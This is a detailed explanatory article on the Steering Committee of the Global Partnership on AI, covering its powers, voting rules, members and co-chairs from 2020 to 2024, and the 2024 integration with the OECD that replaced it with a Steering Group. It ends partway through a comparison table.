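# The Steering Committee of the Global Partnership on AI: its role, members and chairs, and the 2024 integration with the OECD

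## What was the Steering Committee, and what could it decide?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments and independent experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and it started in June 2020 with 15 founding members. Until 2024 it had a Steering Committee, with roughly equal numbers of government representatives and outside experts, which prepared its yearly plan of projects. The committee had limited powers, and the members reduced them further when they rewrote GPAI's rules in November 2022.

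### Origins, and the bodies around the committee

The founders first thought of creating an International Panel on AI. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, traces the idea to a Canadian plan for an AI counterpart to the UN's climate science panel. At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. According to Brookings, the name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

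The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* dates three steps that came before the launch. Canada and France issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018. In October 2019 President Macron announced two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal, and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris. The G7 countries agreed to the launch in May 2020.

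GPAI's design included a steering committee before the organisation had its present name. The French government's undated discussion draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a committee that has members from states, industry, science and civil society, meets two or three times a year, and oversees the panel's functioning "together with participating countries". The draft does not list trade unions or international organisations as members, though both later had their own seats.

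The committee sat below the Council, which included all the member governments, set GPAI's direction and made the final decisions. The Council first met on 4 December 2020, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. The experts had their own body, the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), whose members served as individuals and did not represent a country or an employer. They carried out projects in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

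The Secretariat at the OECD supported the Council and the Steering Committee, while the centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. Japan's NICT in Tokyo later became a third centre, according to GPAI's *Community* page.

### The committee under two sets of rules

GPAI adopted its first Terms of Reference, its governing rules, in 2020. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a public summary updated in November 2021, describes the committee as it worked in those years. On 22 November 2022 the Council met in Tokyo and approved a revised text, GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022). Small differences in wording between the two documents may mean little, since a public summary is less exact than a rulebook, but the differences in the table are larger.

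| | GPAI's FAQ, November 2021 | GPAI's Terms of Reference, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 5 government, 6 non-government | 6 government, 6 expert |
| Purpose | Carries out the Council's direction | A forum for "co-ordination and exchange" between members and experts |
| Work plan | Develops it | Develops it; the Executive Council approves it |
| Working groups | Sets them up | Proposes them; the Executive Council sets them up |
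| Countries applying to join | Assesses them and makes a recommendation to the Council | May send its views to the Executive Council, which assesses them |
| Experts | Selects self-nominated candidates, whom the Council approves | Recommends candidates, whom the Executive Council appoints |

Most of what the committee lost went to the Executive Council. Under the 2022 rules, the Council met once a year as the Ministerial Council and three times a year as the Executive Council, where officials represented every member. Early descriptions don't mention the executive format. GPAI's FAQ described a Council of ministers and deputy ministers, and both GPAI's early account of itself on its website and Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* describe only one council. GPAI therefore seems to have created the Executive Council between November 2021 and November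 2022, most likely in the Tokyo revision. This inference rests on the format's absence from the early descriptions, and it could be wrong if officials had already been meeting less formally.

The 2022 rules give no reason for the sixth government seat either, but it appears to have been added for the Council's outgoing chair. ActuIA, a French AI news site, listed Canada, France and three other governments on an early committee. Canada was GPAI's first chair, so it had no predecessor to seat, and France was next in line. From 2022, the Council's current, incoming and outgoing chairs each had a seat, alongside three other governments. The sixth seat also gave government and non-government members equal numbers, which may have been the aim. In the same revision, GPAI's members reserved one of the three remaining government seats for an emerging or developing country.

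The six expert seats kept their categories. One belonged to the chair of the MEG, and the others went to science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. Experts from the public sector could belong to the MEG, but they could not chair it and had no reserved seat on the committee.

The Steering Committee could fairly be called GPAI's "executive body" in its first two years. It carried out the Council's instructions, set up the working groups and vetted applicants, and GPAI's public descriptions show no standing body of officials between it and the ministers. After Tokyo, the term fits the Executive Council much better. The Executive Council approved the budget and the projects, appointed the experts, and gave direction to the Secretariat and the centres. It also handled the 2024 integration with the OECD, which ended the Steering Committee. It approved the integration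 proposal on 26 June and sent it to ministers (GPAI, 2024).

The committee could make a few decisions itself. It assigned experts to working groups, and if an expert's three-year term ended during a project, it could extend the appointment until the project was finished. It decided which observers to invite to the MEG. It could settle problems with a working group's internal processes or refer them upwards. It could also open a review of whether a member government was acting in line with GPAI's shared values, but expelling a member required a two-thirds vote of the ministers.

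An FAQ published by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, still describes the Steering Committee's role under the older rules. It lists establishing working groups and directing the Secretariat as the committee's tasks, even though it also mentions the Executive Council. The Terms of Reference, which are the better authority, assign both tasks to the Executive Council.

### How a work plan came together

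The work plan was the committee's main product. GPAI prepared its 2023 plan at about the time it changed its rules, so the first steps may have followed older practice. Under the Tokyo text, the process was as follows.

1. The MEG proposed themes for the coming year. The country due to chair the Council next worked them into a proposal, the Executive Council discussed it, and the ministers approved the result.
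2. The Steering Committee wrote guidance for the working groups on how to develop project proposals, in consultation with the Executive Council.
3. Each working group proposed its projects.
4. The committee built the work plan out of these proposals. If it wanted to change one, it had to consult the group that had proposed it.
5. The Executive Council approved the plan, and with it the projects.
6. The working group picked at least three experts to lead each project. Drafts or progress reports went to the committee and the Executive Council for comment, but responsibility for the finished work lay with the experts alone.

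As input to the first step, the experts recommended priorities for the years after 2022 in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, written that year. These included privacy-enhancing technologies, the social effects of foundation models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms can try out new products), and tools to help small companies adopt AI.

The committee's influence lay mainly in the fourth step, when it decided how the proposals fitted together and what the officials would see. Since it worked "based on" the proposals, it presumably had some room to trim or merge them. It could not put a project into effect. If a government objected in the Executive Council, the plan needed the votes of two-thirds of the members. GPAI had 29 members in 2024, so a plan needed 20 votes, and ten governments could stop one that all twelve people on the committee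 supported.

Practice in the first years looks more informal. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report*, the group split itself into five internal committees, on subjects from drug discovery to the governance of social media. It then prioritised two projects for 2021 after "ideation and engagement" with the Steering Committee and the Council. By this account, the experts chose the projects after consulting the governing bodies.

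Members and outside contributors could fund individual projects through the support centres. The centres had to notify both the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance of any significant collaboration. One member's objection was enough to stop the collaboration, but the Steering Committee had no veto.

According to Brookings, two countries oversaw all of the organisation's substantive work through the centres in Montreal and Paris, and the other members felt little ownership of it. If that is right, the formal division of powers between the committee and the Council only partly explains who controlled the work, at least in the early years.

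### Meetings and votes

The committee met twice a year unless it decided otherwise, in person or online. The country chairing the Council and the chair of the MEG presided together. The six government participants had to gather and represent the views of all the members, and the six experts had to do the same for all the GPAI Experts. The OECD Secretariat could attend and contribute as a permanent observer, and the OECD's member countries could follow the meetings through a single rapporteur.

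Proposals usually passed without a vote. A proposal was adopted unless a participant objected, and in a written procedure participants normally had two weeks to do so. If someone objected, GPAI's 2022 rules required a two-thirds majority.

With all twelve seats filled, a two-thirds vote required eight members. The six governments voting together still needed two of the six experts to pass a decision, and the experts likewise needed two governments. Any five members could block a decision, so either group could stop the other even if one of its own members voted with the other side.

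That balance depended on every seat being filled. The rules left a seat vacant if there were too few nominations, and they do not specify whether two-thirds refers to all twelve seats or only to the occupied ones. If it meant the occupied ones and three expert seats were empty, six of the nine remaining votes would be enough, and the governments could pass a decision without any expert's support.

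If the two-thirds threshold also applied to the earlier committee of eleven, which is not certain, a decision there needed eight votes too. The five governments would then have needed the support of three of the six experts. Once governments had a sixth seat, they needed only two experts. The extra government seat made the committee look more even, and on this reckoning it also made it slightly easier for governments to get their way.

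The Steering Committee needed only a simple majority, seven of twelve, to open a review of a member government's conduct. The six experts and one government could therefore have opened a review of another government. The Executive Council could also open one.

The committee could also meet in an extended format, with all member governments and the co-chairs of the working groups attending as observers. Observers could comment if invited, but the committee could not make decisions at these meetings.

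### The experts' complaint

Experts already had seats on the Steering Committee, but by 2022 they wanted more from the governments. In GPAI's 2022 MEG report, they made one overarching request, that the Council and the Steering Committee "take proactive steps to strengthen the relationship" between experts and member governments in 2023. The outgoing MEG chair, who had also co-chaired the Steering Committee for two years, wrote in the foreword that GPAI needed to empower its experts, trust them and listen to them. The chair's experience makes this good evidence that the committee had not closed the gap between experts and governments, although the report gives only the views of the experts who took part in it.

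Part of the trouble went back to GPAI's founding. According to Brookings, many experts joined believing they would recommend AI policy and help make it internationally. The United States and some large European countries had insisted from the outset that policy was a matter for governments, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings blames this misunderstanding for the experts' frustration and for a shortage of useful results. The 2022 rules match the governments' position, directing GPAI to concentrate on applying agreed principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

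The same rules did create more occasions for members and experts to meet, whether or not this was a response to the experts' complaint. The Steering Committee was to propose ways for them to work more closely together. Working groups were to hold workshops on their current projects for interested governments, and could also open their own meetings to them. Governments could observe the MEG's meeting at the annual summit. If there was money for it, the Secretariat was to run a platform for members and experts to keep in touch between meetings.

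On paper, experts and officials now had more contact, but the experts had lost decision-making power. Under the earlier arrangements, a body with an expert majority set up the working groups and assessed new members. From November 2022, officials did both in the Executive Council, which experts could attend only as invited observers. The experts could still influence those decisions through the committee, whose stated purpose included making sure that the Council took their views into account.

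The MEG had asked each government to review the 2023 work plan, consider which projects to adopt, and then join a project's steering group or help apply the project's results on a larger scale. No government had to do so, because GPAI membership carried no legally binding obligations.

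## Who sat on the committee, and who chaired it in each year?

Under GPAI's 2022 Terms of Reference, the MEG chair and an official from the country chairing the Council co-chaired the Steering Committee. Canada, France, Japan and India chaired the Council in turn between 2020 and mid-2024. The MEG had two known chairs in that time, Joanna Shields and Inma Martinez. Official pages name both and three of the four government co-chairs, but the Indian co-chair's name remains unconfirmed.

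### The chairing rule

The Council and the experts each chose a co-chair. Every year the Council elected a country by simple majority to serve one year as Incoming Chair, one as Lead Chair and one as Outgoing Chair. The experts elected the MEG chair annually by majority vote and could re-elect the same person twice, so one expert could co-chair the committee for three years. If the MEG chair could not attend a meeting, another expert on the committee could preside.

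The same arrangement probably applied from 2020. In GPAI's 2022 MEG report, Shields wrote that she had held both expert posts for the past two years, and the known government co-chairs all came from the country that held the chair. But this is evidence of how GPAI worked in practice, and the 2020 rules may have been worded differently.

It also leaves a gap of some months at the beginning, because GPAI launched in June 2020 and Shields's two years go back only to about the end of that year. *Jordan Zed*, GPAI's undated profile of the Canadian official, gives his title as "GPAI Steering Committee Chair", without the "co-". The wording may be loose, or it may date from before the experts had elected a chair.

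| Term | Government co-chair | Expert co-chair | Council chair | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to November 2021 | Jordan Zed (Canada) | Joanna Shields, from about late 2020 | Canada | Official pages for both names; Zed's dates inferred from Canada's term |
| November 2021 to November 2022 | Renaud Vedel (France) | Joanna Shields | France | Official pages for both names; Vedel's dates inferred from France's term |
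| November 2022 to December 2023 | Yoichi Iida (Japan) | Inma Martinez | Japan | Official pages for both names; Iida's dates inferred, with support from a May 2023 list |
| December 2023 to mid-2024 | Unconfirmed, possibly Abhishek Singh (India) | Inma Martinez | India | Official pages for Martinez and for India's term; Singh's name is an inference |

The dates for the government co-chairs are when their countries held the role. A government could have changed its official partway through the year, and GPAI's profiles of Zed, Vedel and Iida give no dates for their time on the committee.

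### The government co-chairs

All three known government co-chairs were senior civil servants. Their profiles cover their careers and contain no remarks from them about the committee.

Zed, a lawyer, was the director general responsible for international affairs at Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development. In an earlier post, he ran the campaign that won Canada a place on the steering committee of the Open Government Partnership, which also brings governments together with outside groups. He later became Assistant Secretary to the Cabinet for AI, according to Carleton University's *Jordan Zed*.

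Vedel came from the French interior ministry. According to GPAI's *Renaud Vedel*, he spent nine years in the national police in budgetary, legal and administrative posts, and later advised the prime minister on home affairs, security and intelligence. From March 2020 he coordinated France's national AI strategy.

Iida was a deputy director-general at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, where he handled relations with the G7 and G20. In 2019 he chaired the G20 task force that discussed and endorsed the group's AI principles. GPAI's *Yoichi Iida* also lists him as chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy since January 2020. GPAI's 2022 rules required the Secretariat to brief that committee on the scope and direction of GPAI's projects, in consultation with the Lead Chair. If Iida held his GPAI and OECD posts at the same time, as the profile suggests, he was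 involved in these briefings for both organizations well before the 2024 integration. By 2025 he was a special policy adviser to his minister, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida*.

Under the rule, the 2024 co-chair should have been an Indian official, and the most likely candidate is Abhishek Singh. At a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, recorded in *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023), a speaker introduced him as the colleague from India who would talk about GPAI's coming summit in New Delhi. Singh later co-chaired bodies of the integrated partnership. Neither fact shows that he co-chaired the Steering Committee, and India could have sent someone else.

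According to Wikipedia, Iida's term ran to 2024, but by then Japan had become the outgoing chair. Japan still had a seat on the committee, so Iida may have stayed on as an ordinary member, which would explain the later end date.

### The expert co-chairs

Shields was chief executive of BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, when the British government identified her as the committee's co-chair in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. She had earlier held senior posts at Facebook and Google and run the social network Bebo, according to her *About Joanna*.

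In her foreword to the 2022 MEG report, she called it a privilege to have chaired the two bodies while GPAI "was finding its feet" during the pandemic. She wanted GPAI, which then had 25 members, to bring in more countries from the Global South, and she thought it vital that governments act on the experts' research. She then handed over to Martinez.

Martinez advised governments and companies on AI, directed a master's programme in AI at Loyola University in Spain, and lectured at Imperial College London's business school. She had been a GPAI Expert since 2021. She signed the foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) as chair of the MEG and co-chair of the Steering Committee, and wrote there that the experts had confirmed her by acclamation for another year. That term would have lasted until late 2024, which is good evidence that she continued as co-chair under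 India.

Martinez described a more active role than the rules suggest. After the release of ChatGPT, the United States asked the MEG chair to set aside the planned order of work and prepare a quick analysis of generative AI. In January 2023 Martinez called together the support centres and the working groups' co-chairs, and on 15 May the experts held a "town hall" with member governments. She credited the quick response to her direct contact with one member, and invited the others to approach the experts in the same way. She did not mention the Steering Committee here, although the United States had a seat on it. By her account, the co-chair's direct contact with a government mattered at least as much as the committee's procedures.

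That September, 80 people from 18 countries attended a workshop in Montreal, where members and experts designed projects together. Martinez wrote that the MEG and the support centres had "fought hard for" the workshop. The committee and the Executive Council approved a faster procedure for adopting projects, which the experts hoped to use for the workshop's ideas. This approval is one of the few specific decisions on record from the term that Iida and Martinez shared.

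### Why published lists disagree

Most of the disagreements are about which country chaired the Council in a given year. Terms ran from one summit to the next, and the summits took place in November or December. France, for example, became Lead Chair at the Paris summit of 11 and 12 November 2021 "for the year ahead", according to *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*, a page on the OECD's AI website. One list can therefore reasonably put France under 2021 and another under 2022.

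GPAI's own member list shows India as "Lead Chair 2024", Japan as outgoing chair and Serbia as incoming chair. PMIndia's *In India, we are witnessing an AI innovation spirit*, an Indian government account of the New Delhi summit in December 2023, also gives 2024 as India's year as chair.

France became Lead Chair at the summit it hosted, and Japan and India appear to have done the same. India hosted the 2023 summit, but Japan was Lead Chair for nearly all of that year. GPAI's 2022 rules can cause confusion here because they made the Lead Chair responsible for hosting the summit, which could suggest that the host had already been in the chair for a year.

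A May 2023 copy of Wikipedia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless lists India's presidency under 2023. The same copy names Iida, a Japanese official, as the committee's government co-chair, which fits a Japanese presidency. In October 2023, the speaker at the Internet Governance Forum session also described Japan as Lead Chair and India as next in line. The speaker was presenting GPAI's own structure, so this description is better evidence than Wikipedia's list.

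In 2022–23, Japan was Lead Chair and India was incoming chair, which made India one of the three countries that led the Council. India's year as Lead Chair was still to come. The Indian government's November 2022 statement listed these roles, but it added to the confusion by also saying that India would "take over the chair" in Tokyo. Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) repeated the claim.

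### The governments

The Council's chairs account for most of the government seats that can be traced.

| Term | Council chairs on the committee | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Canada (Lead), France (incoming) | Three others |
| 2021–22 | France (Lead), Canada (outgoing, inferred), Japan (incoming, inferred) | Not known |
| 2022–23 | Japan (Lead), France (outgoing), India (incoming) | Canada, United States; any sixth government not known |
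| 2023–24 | India (Lead), Japan (outgoing), Serbia (incoming) | United Kingdom, United States |

The first row is based on ActuIA's early list and on France being the next chair. The entries for Canada and Japan in 2021–22 follow from the rotation, assuming it already worked as it did under the 2022 rules.

Citing Indian official sources, ETV Bharat reported that India received more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes in the election for incoming chair. Canada and the United States came next, which gave them the two additional government seats on the committee for 2022–23. The rules approved in Tokyo instead had the Executive Council appoint the governments that were not Council chairs.

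This report also helps to explain the sixth government seat. GPAI probably added it for an emerging or developing country, which the new rules mention separately, rather than for an outgoing chair, because the five governments announced just before the Tokyo meeting already included France as outgoing chair. This also fits the 2020–21 committee, which had three governments besides Canada and France, since Canada had no predecessor to take a seat as outgoing chair.

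It is unclear whether a sixth government took its seat in 2022–23. The speaker at the October 2023 session said the committee had six government representatives, but may only have been describing the rules.

In mid-2024, the governments on the committee were India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a footnote in GPAI's proposal for the integration (GPAI, 2024). India, Japan and Serbia were the three Council chairs, and the United Kingdom and the United States appear to have held the two ordinary appointed seats. If the list is complete, the seat for an emerging or developing country was empty.

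That is an inference, since the footnote lists the countries without matching them to seats. The rules did allow vacant seats. GPAI had members that could plausibly have qualified, including Brazil, Mexico and Senegal, but there is no record of whether any of them stood. Even with the vacancy, the committee included a large developing country, because India was the chair.

Only seven governments appear in these records for the last two terms, although GPAI had 25 members in 2022 and 29 by 2024. The only governments known to have held the additional seats in those terms were Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, all G7 members. India and Serbia, the two governments from outside the G7, sat on the committee because they were Council chairs.

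### The experts

Apart from Shields and Martinez, the experts on the committee are hard to identify. The British government's answer about GPAI mentions "a number of experts" on the committee but names only Shields. GPAI's 2023 MEG report lists the members of all four working groups and their employers, but not who sat on the Steering Committee. Experts' professions are not enough to identify who held each seat, because several people could have qualified for most seats.

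According to the same report, the MEG had about 150 experts, of whom 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government and 2% from trade unions. Science therefore had one reserved seat for about 84 experts, while labour had one for about three. Reserving seats gave the smaller groups a voice they would probably have lost in an open vote. A sector could also gain a second voice if one of its members chaired the MEG, as industry presumably did when Shields, a company's chief executive, was chair.

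Few people could have filled the labour seat, so it may have been vacant at times. The likely candidates in the working group lists include Johan Moesgaard Andersen of the Danish metalworkers' union, Nicolas Blanc of the French union CFE-CGC, and Jenny Grensman of the Swedish Association of Graduate Engineers. Janine Berg of the International Labour Organization and Miguel Luengo-Oroz of the UN were among those who might have qualified for the international organisations' seat. There is no evidence that any of these five held a seat.

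Under the 2022 rules, the Steering Committee's expert members also sat on the editorial committee for the experts' annual report, alongside the MEG chair and the working groups' co-chairs.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, joined the Council and the Steering Committee as an observer in December 2020, according to India Education Diary, and offered to help GPAI recruit members from Africa. This observer role was separate from the expert seat for international organisations.

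## How was the 2024 integration with the OECD decided, and what part did the committee play?

The integration began with a problem over hosting GPAI's Secretariat. The OECD housed it under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to GPAI's concept note of 26 June 2024, which set out the integration, members negotiated in 2023 but failed to agree on a replacement. They then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to choose a lasting model.

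The concept note does not explain why the talks failed. The *Activity Report* of CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, for the year to March 2024 describes negotiations between GPAI's members and the OECD, so the members may have disagreed with their host as well as with each other.

Ministers gave no public hint of a merger. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which they approved in New Delhi on 13 December, they promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". The declaration mentions the OECD as the source of GPAI's AI principles and as one of several bodies GPAI should work with to avoid duplication. It does not mention the hosting agreement. Yet at the same summit the Executive Council and the ministers welcomed the Chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future structure. Some of them may have hoped the group would find GPAI an independent home,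 which was one of the options it later put forward.

### From two options to one

The working group began with 18 of GPAI's 29 members. The dates up to 28 June in this table come from the concept note.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2024 | Small working group | Met five times |
| 7 March | Executive Council | Chose one of the group's two options |
| 4 June | Executive Council | Approved a draft, subject to clearer wording on the support centres |
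| 7 June | Secretariat | Posted a revised text, which it changed again at one member's request |
| 26 June | Executive Council | Agreed the final wording and sent it to ministers |
| 28 June | Ministerial Council | Deadline for written comments, with silence counting as approval |
| 3–4 July | Ministerial Council | Announced the partnership in New Delhi |
| 26 July | EU member states | Completed the EU's own approval |

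The first option would have kept GPAI's governance structure and moved its Secretariat out of the OECD. The second was a new joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. 7 March was the decisive date for the Steering Committee, because the first option would presumably have preserved it and the second replaced GPAI's governing bodies.

The concept note does not record a vote or the arguments on each side. Time probably counted against the first option, because less than four months of the extension remained and the members would have needed to find a new host, agree terms with it and move the staff. When they chose the second option, they asked the working group to preserve GPAI's identity and brand, include a wide range of countries, make the partnership serve its members, and keep the experts and support centres involved.

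The ministers had two days to comment on the final text. GPAI's 2022 rules normally allowed two weeks, but the Lead Chair could shorten the period after consulting the other two chairs. India, as Lead Chair, presumably did so after consulting Japan and Serbia. The deadline fell on a Friday, and the hosting extension ran out that Sunday.

No public record shows whether any minister commented. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024), an Indian news report citing unnamed government insiders, still predicted "final negotiations" on 3 July. *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, also reported that members reached a consensus that day after "extensive discussions and deliberations". These talks may have concerned the wording of the ministers' declaration, since the concept note did not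 change. GPAI's New Delhi declaration (2024) links to the version that officials had approved on 26 June, and OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still refers readers to the note for full details of GPAI's structure.

In the declaration, the ministers recalled their earlier dedication to GPAI's independent identity but did not renew it. They instead reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership, then announced the partnership with the OECD.

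The EU, a GPAI member in its own right, finished its approval more than three weeks later. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that all delegations voted for the declaration and the concept note, which it classed as "non-binding instruments". The notice does not explain how this vote relates to the June deadline or the July announcement. Because the texts were not legally binding, the delay probably made little practical difference.

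### Costs and duplication

The concept note's main argument was efficiency. GPAI and the OECD each had staff, expert groups and meetings devoted to AI, and a single Secretariat would replace "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". Members had already tried to limit the overlap. Under the 2022 rules, GPAI invited the OECD into each working group so that the experts would not repeat the OECD's work.

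Under integration, the partnership would also follow the OECD's financial rules, so it would not need a separate funding memorandum of the kind members had failed to agree on in 2023.

Before the integration, GPAI's members each contributed EUR 54,000 to the Secretariat. In the new partnership, members that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would initially pay EUR 20,000 a year, and the others would owe no separate fee. Countries outside the OECD that already took part in its working party on AI as "Participants" would pay only the GPAI fee.

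If all 29 members had paid in full, the old contributions would have raised about EUR 1.6 million a year. The new fee applied to six countries and could raise at most EUR 120,000. The Secretariat would therefore depend mainly on the OECD's core budget, which the OECD's own members fund. The concept note predicts savings from the merger but gives no estimate of them, so the overall cost of the work is unclear, even though fees would be lower.

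Brookings also considered money a reason for the change. GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Governments found it almost impossible to fund centres that belonged to another government. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's Secretariat had much less. However, the support centres had their own national funding, and Canada and France provided the basic budget for projects.

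Brookings also supported the merger because of the OECD's record. While experts and governments in GPAI disagreed about GPAI's purpose, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a system for classifying AI and a project to track AI incidents, which drew experts towards it. The concept note contains no such criticism of GPAI. GPAI's members had to agree on the text, which would have made it difficult to describe the organisation's failings frankly.

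### What the June changes protected

Members made two sets of changes in June. The first, which the Executive Council requested on 4 June, concerned the support centres. The concept note does not show which wording is new, but under its final version each centre has a place in the new governing structure and can propose projects.

It also allows the centres and experts to run projects outside the partnership's official programme, under a related brand. Members would have three weeks to comment on a proposal. The note does not mention the single-member veto that had applied to the centres' major collaborations. In return, the centres and experts would get no money from the partnership's budget for these projects and could not use the full GPAI brand without the members' approval.

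These provisions protected Canada, France and Japan, which paid for the centres and might otherwise have lost their influence over the work. They also helped experts who wanted to keep building practical tools, because the OECD's strength was policy.

The second set of changes came from a single member, which the concept note does not name, and dealt with equal footing and control of the budget. All members, whether or not they belonged to the OECD, would decide on working methods by consensus, and the note rules out "distinctions or disparities" between them in any part of the partnership's operation. According to the note, arrangements were also under way to make citizens of every member country eligible for jobs in the Secretariat.

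The changes mainly benefited the six GPAI countries outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They had been full members of GPAI and were about to enter a partnership with 38 OECD members under OECD rules. One of the six probably requested the changes, though this is unconfirmed. The ministers repeated the guarantee of equality in the New Delhi declaration.

The budget clause gave the same countries some control over what they paid. The partnership would approve its own budget, including the fee for members outside the OECD's core budget. Since it would decide by consensus, any of the six could in principle block an increase. But this control was limited, because the partnership's budget would ultimately form part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD members adopt.

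### The committee's part

There is no record of the Steering Committee making a decision on the integration. According to the concept note, the proposal came from the working group, the Secretariat and the Executive Council, and ministers acknowledged the same three bodies in the New Delhi declaration. The concept note mentions the committee only in the transitional arrangements, which use the committee's list of countries to help fill a new body for the rest of 2024.

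The declaration's omission of the committee is weak evidence on its own, because the ministers had also left the committee out of their 2023 declaration, in which they praised the experts, the Secretariat and the support centres. The concept note is better evidence because it describes the process meeting by meeting, and a formal decision or opinion from the committee would have belonged in that account.

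The governments on the committee still had a say in the decision because every member government sat on the Executive Council. Some of them may also have joined the working group, but the concept note does not list its 18 members. The committee's experts had no vote on the Executive Council, so bypassing the committee reduced their influence more than it reduced the governments'.

GPAI's 2022 rules required the Executive Council to review the Terms of Reference and other key governing documents at least every three years "in consultation with the Steering Committee". The Council could also start a review early. Any changes needed a two-thirds vote of the ministers.

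Whether this rule applied in 2024 is debatable. The concept note presents the integration as a new partnership and never calls it a revision of the Terms of Reference, so members could have argued that no review had taken place. But the integration replaced most of the structure that the Terms had created, and the rule would have offered the experts little protection if it required consultation on small amendments but not on full replacement. The committee's stated purpose of bringing the experts' views to the Council also suggests that the rule applied.

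The committee may have discussed the plan without any public record. Under GPAI's rules, GPAI was to publish information about the committee's discussions, for example in summaries, but no summary of a 2024 meeting has been found. Abhishek Singh, who was most likely India's co-chair, described the negotiations in a message for GPAI's summit report (2024). He wrote that India was working with the OECD, GPAI's member states and the Global South on the organisation's future, but he did not mention the committee.

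### Reactions from experts, centres and governments

The experts' published plans for 2024 contain no sign that they expected GPAI's structure to change. In GPAI's 2023 MEG report, published that November, they listed 25 projects for 2024, 12 of them new, and invited governments to adopt some of them. No public comment on the integration has been found from the MEG chair, Inma Martinez, or from the MEG as a body.

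The concept note provided for the Secretariat to inform all the experts that the partnership existed, rather than consult them beforehand. Officials gave one such update to the OECD's expert group on AI futures on 14 November 2024, according to a meeting summary from the OECD (2025). That group came from the OECD's own network, so the briefing does not show how the MEG's members learned of the change.

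CEIMIA's response was positive but cautious. The chair of its board called 2023–24 a "significant transition period", and the centre expected closer coordination with the OECD to give it a chance to stand out for its management of applied projects. Its priorities for the next year included building up its own projects and finding more sources of funding. These plans would also have served as a precaution against losing its role in GPAI, though CEIMIA did not present them that way. Its report may predate the final decision.

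The only comment found for the Paris centre is in a job advertisement from Inria, the French research institute that runs it. The advertisement describes GPAI as entering a new phase, with more impact now that it is part of the OECD. Because it was written to attract applicants, it is weak evidence of what the centre's staff thought of the decision.

Governments supported the integration, but accounts of it differed. Firstpost presented it as India's successful effort to bring OECD countries into GPAI, and reported a plan to reach 65 members by the following February. The Australian Government instead described GPAI as moving into the OECD's structure. The Government of Slovenia called it a merger in *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024), while the OECD's announcement (2024) used the phrase "joining forces".

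Australia's description fits the administrative arrangements best, because the Secretariat, the budget and the procedures were all the OECD's. India could cite the GPAI name and equal rights for countries outside the OECD. The concept note gives the partnership no regulatory powers, although Firstpost's headline called GPAI "the global AI regulator".

In the summit report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the agreement as proof of his country's leadership on AI. GPAI's members were still praising the decision two years later. In GPAI's Council statement (2026), ministers and heads of delegation "underlined the success" of the partnership and credited it with bringing technical developments to policymakers' attention. They were judging their own decision, and no comparable assessment by the former MEG has been found.

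## What replaced the committee, and who leads GPAI now?

The Steering Group replaced the Steering Committee in the second half of 2024. It prepares decisions for the Plenary, where every member government has a seat, but cannot make them itself. The experts lost their co-chair and their votes but gained a regular place at meetings they could previously attend only by invitation. Singapore and Korea are GPAI's co-chairs for 2026.

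### The new bodies

GPAI's ministers still meet as the Council. Under the concept note GPAI's members approved in June 2024, the Council sets the general direction of the work and endorses the Plenary's decisions. It normally meets once a year, and the country holding the chair is expected to pay for the meeting.

The Plenary took over most of the Executive Council's work. It meets at least twice a year to approve the programme of work and the budget, admit new members and clear reports for publication. Members decide by consensus, at the meeting or in writing, so a single government can stop a work plan, which took ten governments in the old Executive Council.

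Between Plenary meetings, the Steering Group works on agendas, membership and the programme of work. The concept note suggests monthly meetings and describes the group as "non-decisional". All its participants, including those from outside government, can propose agenda items and projects.

For each report, the Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, and the Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on it. The Secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary approves it for publication. Under the 2022 rules, experts led each project and were solely responsible for the result. Losing control of the official reports may matter more to many of them than losing seats on a committee that met twice a year.

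### The committee and the group compared

The left-hand column follows GPAI's 2022 Terms of Reference, and the right-hand column follows the concept note.

| | Steering Committee | Steering Group |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 6 governments and 6 experts | Interested member countries and the EU, stakeholder bodies, the three support centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups; no fixed size |
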